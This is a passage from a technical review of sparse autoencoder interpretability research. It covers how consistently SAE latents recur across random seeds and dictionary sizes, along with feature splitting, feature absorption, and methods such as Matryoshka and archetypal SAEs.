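Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one layer's neurons in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed. They matched the latents twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions, and called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42 percent of the latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, an SAE with 131,000 latents shared 30 percent of them with an SAE trained from a different seed.

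The remaining latents are called orphans. The similarities of the matched pairs formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so most latents had either a close counterpart or nothing similar.

Seven more runs on Pythia brought the total to nine. On average, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of returning in each new run, independently of the other runs, only 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent, would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to return. Some appear in almost every run, and many seem to depend on a particular initialization. The share without a counterpart fell slowly with each added run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

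The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier researchers had used fewer latents and the older penalty, which helps explain why they found more than 90 percent agreement on GPT-2.

Some orphans have clear meanings. One latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where the latent would be active. Its partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more runs generally had better descriptions, but a good description did not guarantee that a latent would reappear. Paulo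 and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition rather than a full list of the features the network uses.

### A shared seed

Agreement between SAEs can be misleading when they share a seed. Gemma Scope is a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models, and many researchers use it instead of training their own. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. They think another group's success in matching the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs from neighboring layers probably depended on this shared seed.

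Two SAEs with the same shape and seed start with identical weights. Latent 500, for example, begins with the same direction in both, and if training moves it only moderately, the two versions will still be similar at the end. This similarity is pseudo-robustness, and the shared seed is like the fixative in the mesosome case. To treat agreement within Gemma Scope as evidence for a feature, one would first have to retrain some of the SAEs from other seeds.

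Most seed experiments also train every run on the text in the same order. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but it makes the runs less independent.

### Ninety-six runs

A few training runs are enough to measure how much two dictionaries overlap, but estimating how often a particular latent returns takes many more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The fraction of those 95 with a match estimates the latent's probability of returning.

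The average was about 0.75. Many latents returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and relatively few were in between. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it returned in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5 percent. Depending on the comparison, 45 to 52 percent of the latents were stable and 8 to 10 percent were unstable.

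They then tested how much each group matters by setting some latents to zero and measuring the damage. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for unstable latents being active less often (on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones). Removing the unstable latents made the SAE's reconstruction only slightly worse, while removing the stable ones made it considerably worse. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token predictions when they inserted the damaged reconstruction into the model.

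This result has two possible explanations. Stable latents may be closer to the network's real features, or they may be stable because they contribute most to reconstruction. The training loss penalizes reconstruction error, so it only weakly constrains latents that contribute little. A rare and weak feature of the network could therefore be unstable and still be real, like the rare luminance units in the retina.

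Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. Unstable latents were mostly active on punctuation, formatting and word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable latents responded to text ranging from single words to expressions of purpose such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32 percent of those of stable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the descriptions, it sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy.

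### Different directions in the same region

An unstable latent is not necessarily noise, because two runs might learn different directions within the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such regions by examining the subspace that the unstable latents span together.

Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of directions is spread. It was 59 to 65 percent of the full 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80 percent for stable ones. The most important dimensions of the unstable latents in one run captured the unstable latents of another run almost as well as that second run's own most important dimensions did. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable latents in one run from their decoder directions also worked nearly as well on another run.

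These subspaces are so large that they would overlap considerably whatever the network does, which limits what their overlap can show. An effective rank of 59 percent corresponds to about 450 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size contains, on average, 59 percent of the squared length of any vector. The comparison of only the most important dimensions is more informative, although those dimensions may partly reflect the directions in which the activations vary most.

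To test whether a shared region can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions were spread over the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. Across seeds, the SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recognizable from run to run. The experiment shows that a shared region can produce unstable latents, but they acknowledge it does not prove every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

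If the explanation is right, a region of activation space can pass the seed test even when the individual latents in it fail. The region may then be a real part of the network, although its division into latents is not. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve differential equations, reports a mean matched similarity of only about 0.35 between seeds and similarly describes the dictionaries as "different but equally valid decompositions". Comparing seeds alone cannot settle whether a single correct decomposition could exist, because that also depends on the mathematics of the problem.

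### An untrained network as a control

Gerasimov and colleagues also provided the better baseline by training SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of these SAEs' latents were stable and most were unstable over a wide range of similarity thresholds. The SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 had a large group of stable latents over the same range.

The comparison between the trained and random networks is the best evidence that agreement between seeds tells us something about the network. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same architecture and SAE recipe for both, so the recipe alone cannot explain the agreement. The automatic descriptions did not reveal the difference between the networks, because many latents of the random network also received high scores. But the control does not show that the trained network uses the stable directions individually. Training gives the activations more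 structure, and an SAE can reliably find structure that later layers use in some other form.

The share of unstable features fell early in training, then leveled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens. It also varied widely between settings, so no single figure describes how stable SAE features are. In GPT-2 dictionaries with 16,384 latents, it fell from 22 percent in layer 4 to 3 percent in layer 10. In layer 7 of Pythia 160M, it rose from 6 percent with 16,384 latents to 47 percent with 65,536, but in layer 4 of GPT-2 a larger dictionary reduced it.

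### Why 75 percent and 30 percent are compatible

If latents return in 75 percent of the other runs on average, then a typical pair of runs will share 75 percent of its latents by the same rule, so this figure can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent. The two figures differ for two main reasons.

Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents by decoder direction alone, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match and to pair each latent with the same partner. The decoder rule can therefore count latents that have the same direction but are active on different inputs. Whether latents are matched by nearest neighbor or one-to-one makes almost no difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the sets of matching latents overlapped by 98 percent.

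Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both kinds of matching rule to the same dictionaries, which they had trained directly on images of handwritten digits. They found a match in another run for 48 percent of the latents when they compared decoder direction alone, but for fewer than 2 percent under the stricter rule.

| Source | SAE trained on | Latents | Must the encoder match too? | Latents that match |
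|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Yes | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Yes | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | No | 75% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Images of digits | 1,568 | No | 48% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Images of digits | 1,568 | Yes | 1.7% |

The other source is the setting. The Llama dictionary was eight times as large as the GPT-2 one, came from a much larger model and described the output of a layer's neurons instead of the residual stream. Without an experiment that changes one of these at a time, we cannot say how much each contributes.

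The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of latents matched the reference by a strict rule after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Reconstruction approached the quality of the reference long before the latents settled, so researchers who stop training when the reconstruction looks good may be naming latents that a longer run would not contain.

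Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two SAEs converge to the same latents as the amount of training data grows, but only under two strong assumptions: training must reach the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. If it isn't unique, the two SAEs can learn different latents no matter how much data they are trained on.

### The call for consistency

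Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that the field should measure and improve agreement between runs instead of accepting low agreement. They point out that if latents change with every run, researchers have to relabel them each time, and any mechanism described in terms of those latents is hard to confirm. They propose reporting a consistency score with every SAE and argue that high consistency is attainable, citing a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M.

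The score of 0.80 is the mean cosine similarity of the latents after one-to-one matching, not the share of features that return. It could come from pairs that all have a similarity of 0.80, or from a dictionary in which three quarters of the latents return exactly and the rest have partners with a similarity of 0.2. Song and colleagues also tried many training settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest score across three runs, so 0.80 is what careful tuning can achieve, not what an arbitrary SAE will have.

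Similarity varied widely with how often latents were active, which the average doesn't show. The 127 rarest latents, each active at most about twice per million tokens, had a mean similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the 33 most frequent had 0.96. Matched latents with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated how close their descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs, though each average is based on only 20 pairs.

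Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than SAEs with the older penalty, which contradicts Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues agreed with Paulo and Belrose, finding that SAEs with the older penalty had 76 to 81 percent stable latents and almost no unstable ones, while TopK SAEs had 50 to 62 percent stable latents but usually reconstructed the activations better. The method of scoring may explain part of the conflict. In Song and colleagues' experiments, many latents in SAEs with the older penalty activated very rarely, and such latents lower a mean taken over the whole dictionary. Song and colleagues also tuned each type of SAE for its own best score, whereas the others compared types at similar sparsity.

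Song and colleagues showed with artificial data that training runs can disagree even when each is nearly right. They generated data from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The learned directions matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77. With twice as many latents as true directions, several latents can fit the same direction about equally well, and each run learns a different selection. Disagreement between runs therefore does not prove that the latents are artifacts. However, we do not know the true directions in real networks, and Song and colleagues designed their artificial data to be sparse.

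### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so a way to predict which latents will return would be useful. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, a smaller relative of Pythia 160M, and tried to predict the stable latents from six numbers computed from a single run. Using all six numbers, they could score a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

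The best single predictor of whether a latent returned was neighbor crowding, the mean similarity between the latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. It scored 0.82, while how often a latent is active scored only 0.61. Latents in crowded regions returned more often, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices.

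A trivial possible reason is that, in a crowded region, a latent may easily have a neighbor in the other dictionary with a similarity above 0.7 even if the two don't correspond. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when the matched latents are active. The typical correlation between a latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for its second-best match. The agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. So the matches are real, at least in the sense that both latents respond to the same tokens.

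They also rotated one of the dictionaries at random, which keeps the distances between its latents but removes any relation to the other dictionary. No pair then reached a similarity of 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted anything. This rules out an effect of crowding alone. But the rotation also removes the relation to the activations both SAEs were trained on, so the test can't show whether the latents agree because they match units of the network or because they fit the same data.

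The prediction method transferred to larger Pythia models with little loss, but less well to GPT-2. It replaces extra training runs but isn't a new way of examining the network, since Lim and colleagues first had to learn from several runs what stable latents look like. All their runs also processed the text in the same order, which they say probably makes the latents easier to match.

The share of stable latents again depends on the training settings. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with 8,192 latents, 64 percent of latents were stable when 64 were active at once, but only 3 percent were when 256 were active. Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer of the same model and found that fewer than 10 percent had a match by decoder direction at any sparsity they tried. Dictionary size may explain some of this difference, and other details of training probably explain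 the rest.

### Making the runs agree

Several groups have tried to make SAEs more stable, using three different methods. Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights to the loss. On Pythia 70M, this raised the share of strictly matching latents from under 2 percent to about 35 percent, counting only latents that were still alive after training. But in the case they examined most closely, about 90 percent of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

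Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly finds a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar features, but they did not make that comparison. Not all of the surviving latents are clear, since 115 of the 300 they sampled did not get a valid description.

Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the latents that recurred most often as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. The evidence for these latents is that they had already recurred in runs that weren't set up to reproduce them. The new SAE's stability adds no further evidence, because its latents were chosen for being stable.

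In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of actual activations, whereas an ordinary SAE can put it anywhere in activation space. To make this practical for millions of images, they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centers instead of the activations themselves. The SAE learns only the weights of the averages, and in a relaxed version also a small deviation from them.

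On the image model DINOv2, the mean similarity between matched directions from different seeds was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.93 for relaxed archetypal SAEs. Both explained about 89 percent of the variance in the activations. The archetypal method may not transfer easily to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text and could not get a competitive reconstruction.

### Is engineered stability evidence?

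Agreement between two SAEs is informative only if the training runs could have disagreed, so it tells us little when a constraint leaves them little room to do so. In the extreme case, a researcher who fixes the seed and everything else will get the same dictionary each time, and the second copy adds no information. A dictionary of directions that somebody wrote down by hand would also be perfectly stable.

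Archetypal SAEs are between that extreme and an ordinary SAE. Their cluster centers stay fixed during training. In the code that Fel and colleagues published, the weights start as an identity matrix and the deviations start at zero, so each direction begins exactly at a cluster center. Runs that use the same centers therefore begin with the same dictionary whatever their seed, as the SAEs in Gemma Scope did. Part of the rise from 0.54 to 0.93 may come from this shared starting point rather than from the data.

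A constraint's effect on the evidence depends on how often false candidates return. Suppose that, without a constraint, a return is as strong evidence as one check in the earlier table, which wrongly confirms 30 percent of false candidates and raises the probability that a candidate is real from 0.5 to 0.75. If a constraint makes 95 percent of real candidates and 90 percent of false ones return, the dictionaries become much more consistent, but a return raises that probability only from 0.5 to 0.51.

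Adding a constraint can be legitimate. Every SAE already requires sparsity, which helps if the network's features really are sparse. Ordinary SAEs may be unstable because their constraints are too weak, and another constraint would help if it were true of the network. But the result would then be supported by the constraint being true, not by the agreement between runs, which only follows from imposing the constraint.

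Evidence other than stability can support a constraint. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, ran them through image models and checked whether the SAEs had a separate latent for each object. Archetypal SAEs scored about 0.95 and TopK SAEs about 0.82. Simple clustering scored only 0.77, so the clusters alone do not explain the advantage. Fel and colleagues also found that archetypal directions were closer to the directions that image classifiers use to tell classes apart. These checks have known answers, and they support the method in a way that its stability does not.

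Following Gerasimov and colleagues' control, researchers could measure how much stability a constraint creates by training archetypal or weight-penalized SAEs on both a trained and an untrained network. If the runs agreed equally well on both, the constraint would be responsible for the agreement. Researchers could also vary the constraint along with the seed, for example by computing the cluster centers from different images and starting the weights at random. A latent that still returned would be less likely to be a product of one particular version of the constraint.

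## What happens to features when the dictionary grows?

Retraining with a new seed keeps the researcher's choices the same, including the number of latents. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers have to choose a dictionary size, and published dictionaries range from a few hundred latents to the 16 million that Gao and colleagues trained. If latents match parts of the network, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add more. Larger dictionaries add new latents, but they also split old ones, combine them and leave gaps in when they activate.

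### Feature splitting

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary divides into several in a larger one. They had trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same small language model. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary had one base64 latent, active on every token of such strings. The middle one had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the largest had many more.

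One of the three latents was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It was active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The digit latent also gave much less support to digits as the next token than the other two did. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, which merges neighboring digits into one token, so one digit token never follows another. The split therefore reflects a difference that matters for predicting text.

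The same holds for a latent in the smallest dictionary that is active on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The largest dictionary has a latent for "the" in machine learning texts that makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for "the" in abstract algebra that makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features". These would lie in tight clusters, and a smaller dictionary would cover each cluster with a single, more general latent. A small dictionary would then be a summary of a large one, and finding the correct size would matter less. But they saw that latents could both split and merge from one dictionary to the next, so the refinement was "more complex than a tree". In a January 2024 update on its Transformer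 Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team wrote that it was still finding interpretable features but lacked clear evidence that they were the true ones.

### Which latents are new

Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested the conjecture in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into others). To test completeness, they invented SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, it carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

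Testing every combination would take too long, so as a rule of thumb they counted a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller dictionary. They used this threshold for eight SAEs from one layer of GPT-2, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, and lowered it to 0.4 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43 percent) had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated that about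 one third of latents represent new concepts when a dictionary doubles in size.

Leask and colleagues could turn one dictionary into the next larger one by adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. On average, both steps improved the reconstruction, and the improvement continued at every size they tested. The error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and the last doubling still lowered it by 6 percent. So the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the largest probably is too.

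Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, which is not what we would expect if each latent split into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can have one latent for each of the six, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This description is sparser, but the larger SAE has no latent for "blue".

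The 0.7 threshold classifies some of these combinations as restatements and others as novel. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles, a latent halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each and just counts as a restatement. A latent that is an equal mix of three directions at right angles to each other has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it counts as novel. Leask and colleagues checked the rule on one pair of dictionaries and found that latents below the threshold tended to lower the error, so most of them probably add something. But the count of novel latents may include some that only recombine old ones.

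### Latents made of latents

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on a network's activations. This meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions, and it explained 55 percent of their variance.

A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby split into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R, and one for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check such decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly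 for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, while guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The wrong options were random latents, though, so a rough match of topic was often enough to pick the right one.

The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Leask and colleagues take this as a sign that large-dictionary latents are compounds of small-dictionary ones. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture also predicts this resemblance, because if fine features lie in tight clusters, both a small SAE and a meta-SAE should find the cluster centers. The examples better distinguish the two explanations. If the conjecture were right, a latent at the edge of a cluster would break down into the cluster's center and a remainder, but the Einstein latent breaks down into science, Germany and fame, which overlap without any one containing another.

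Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, and they advise choosing the size that suits the task. They studied two small models and no very large SAEs. Also, 45 percent of the variance in the decoder directions remains unexplained, so some latents may have a part that does not decompose.

### Why the loss rewards absorption

The words that start with E and R in those decompositions reflect another effect of dictionary size. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that a latent can appear to track a general property but fail to activate on some cases of it, because more specific latents activate instead. They called this "feature absorption".

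Suppose a network has orthogonal directions for "starts with L" and "lion", and both are present with strength 1 when the word is "lion". An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs both latents, so its sparsity penalty, without the factor λ, is 1 + 1 = 2. The SAE could instead point its "lion" latent along the sum of the two directions, using only that latent for the word. The sum has length √2, so a decoder direction of length one needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild the same activation. This lowers the penalty from 2 to about 1.41 without making the reconstruction worse.

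| Dictionary | Active on "lamp" | Active on "lion" | Penalty on "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "Starts with L" at 1 | "Starts with L" at 1, "lion" at 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing latent | "Starts with L" at 1 | "Lion" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

For this to work, the "starts with L" latent must not activate on "lion". Its encoder row can be the "starts with L" direction minus the "lion" direction, which gives 1 on "lamp" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "lion". The latent's decoder direction does not change.

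Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which decoder directions may have any length, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. Their proof covers every degree of absorption δ, from none (0) to complete (1). With directions of length one, the penalty on "lion" at degree δ is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which is 2 at δ = 0, about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Training that follows this path therefore keeps lowering the penalty until absorption is complete. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active latents to represent something else.

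Absorption works because "lion" never occurs without "starts with L", so a single latent can represent both whenever "lion" appears. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAEs recovered them perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, its parent, absorption appeared. When the dependent feature occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1 when both occurred.

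Absorption also requires a "lion" latent, so it depends on dictionary size. A small dictionary has too few latents to give individual words their own, so its "starts with L" latent has to cover them all. In a larger dictionary, more words have their own latents, and the "starts with L" latent may fail to fire on any of those words.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical study of which dictionaries minimize the loss, treats absorption as a kind of splitting. In absorption, the general latent becomes a separate category covering the cases the specific latents don't. Ordinary splitting and absorption both replace a hierarchy with categories that never occur together, which lowers the loss.

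*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the proof covers only one family of dictionaries and does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. Trained SAEs may also not reach the best dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 training runs on artificial data with nested features and a known dictionary. No run recovered the whole dictionary or produced the clean merges that theory predicts. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but few latents matched a true feature. The clean absorption in the four-feature example may therefore be only one way that SAEs fail on nested features.

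### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues chose a feature whose correct value is known, the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on labeled examples to read the letter from the activations. Then they looked for the SAE latents that matched each probe.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". A latent for "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found that removing this latent's contribution reduced the model's ability to name the first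 letter of "short" much more than removing any other latent's. Removing only the part of the latent that did not lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

Gemma uses "starts with S" information when it spells "short", as it does for other words that start with S, so the gap is in the SAE's latent. A researcher who treated the latent as a part of the network would wrongly conclude that "short" was an exception.

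Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words whose letter the probe gets right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the mean rate reached about 0.35 in a broad sweep of dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorption or the general latent is still weakly active. It also covers only spelling, so the rates for other properties could be quite different.

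Splitting a feature does less harm when the new latents leave no gaps. In another Gemma Scope SAE, the letter L had one latent for lowercase and one for uppercase. Chanin and colleagues consider such a split harmless because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter.

### The sparsity setting

An SAE's sparsity also affects its latents. Chanin and colleagues found that in very sparse SAEs, first-letter latents were rarely active on words starting with a different letter but missed many words starting with their own. In less sparse SAEs, they missed fewer words but were often active on words starting with other letters. The best balance came at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and no SAE did as well as the probes.

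In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value. An SAE whose L0 is too low mixes features that tend to occur together, because this improves the reconstruction, and one whose L0 is too high finds other solutions that also mix features. They propose a measure that identifies the correct L0 in toy models. In language models, it agrees with the L0 at which single latents work best as classifiers. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If so, agreement between seeds would not reveal the mixing, because every run uses the same L0.

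Artificial data support the idea that there is a best number of active latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), the data had four known structures present at a time. SAEs captured these structures best when about four latents were active, and did worse with fewer or more.

*HiPACE* (2026) gives a formula for one such switch. It applies when k related concepts, such as several kinds of fruit, are active at once. Each concept has a part in common with the others and a part of its own, of length α. A single latent for the common part incurs a penalty of λ and leaves an error of α² for each concept, for a total of λ + kα². Separate latents incur a penalty of kλ and leave no error. The two totals are equal when λ = α²k/(k − 1), and above that value the single latent has the lower total. With α = 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 0.5 for two concepts and at about 0.31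 for five. *HiPACE* uses "absorption" for the case in which the common latent replaces the separate ones, whereas Chanin and colleagues use it for the case in which the specific latent takes over. The same network can therefore yield either a "fruit" latent or separate "apple" and "pear" latents, depending on the λ that the researcher picks.

Smaller dictionaries also distort features. An SAE with too few latents merges features, which researchers call hedging. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* attributes hedging to the reconstruction error, while absorption comes from the sparsity requirement. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so researchers have to balance the two when choosing a size.

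### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to have both general and specific latents. Bussmann and colleagues train several nested dictionaries, each containing all the smaller ones. In their main experiment, the full SAE had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors at all five sizes.

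In the example above, absorption no longer lowers the total loss unless λ is very large. If the "starts with L" latent in the smallest dictionary does not fire on "lion", and the "lion" latent exists only in a larger dictionary, every nested reconstruction without the "lion" latent lacks the "starts with L" direction. This adds a squared error of 1 to each of those reconstructions, while absorption reduces the penalty by only 0.59λ.

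Bussmann and colleagues compared their Matryoshka SAEs with other SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each input. The Matryoshka SAEs needed one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAEs needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less of the variance (70 percent instead of 72) and took about 50 percent longer to train.

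For example, in a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one that was active on words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, its counterpart was not active on "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the narrow latents and a broad one that was still active on the names.

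Bussmann and colleagues infer that the faults of large SAEs come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental limits. This is convincing for first letters, because the probes provide an answer that does not depend on any SAE. The hierarchy is weaker evidence about the network, because the loss pushes the small dictionaries to learn general latents whether or not the network has corresponding general parts. The researcher also chooses the nested sizes, and the loss does not guarantee that two runs or two sparsity settings will produce the same latents. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, still lists splitting and absorption among the main challenges of the method.

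### How far a latent stays the same

Wimsatt's third step is to find how far an agreement extends and what conditions it depends on. Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes varies with the layer. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), a study of networks trained on molecules, reports that in early layers, over 80 percent of a smaller dictionary's latents reappeared in a larger one with a similarity above 0.9. Fewer did in deeper layers. Agreement across seeds often falls as dictionaries grow, as Paulo and Belrose found, though Gerasimov and colleagues found exceptions. The latents that reappear across seeds are also much more likely than the others to have a match in the next layer's dictionary.

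The answer also depends on whether we match latents by decoder direction or by activity. An absorbed latent can keep exactly the same decoder direction while no longer activating on some of its original inputs. The "starts with L" latent would then count as unchanged if we match by direction, but its activity would differ more from the original each time another word gets its own latent. Much of the reported agreement between dictionary sizes is based on decoder directions, so it is stronger evidence that certain directions recur than that latents active on the same inputs do.

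*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the number of features can stop growing as the dictionary grows. It tested small networks that had learned a few simple logical tasks, using dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the layer. With a moderate or strong sparsity penalty, the feature count leveled off. With a weak penalty it rose across all the sizes tested, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. We would expect a plateau if the network had a fixed stock of features. But these tasks offer few features to find, whereas the GPT-2 dictionaries were still improving at 98,304 latents.

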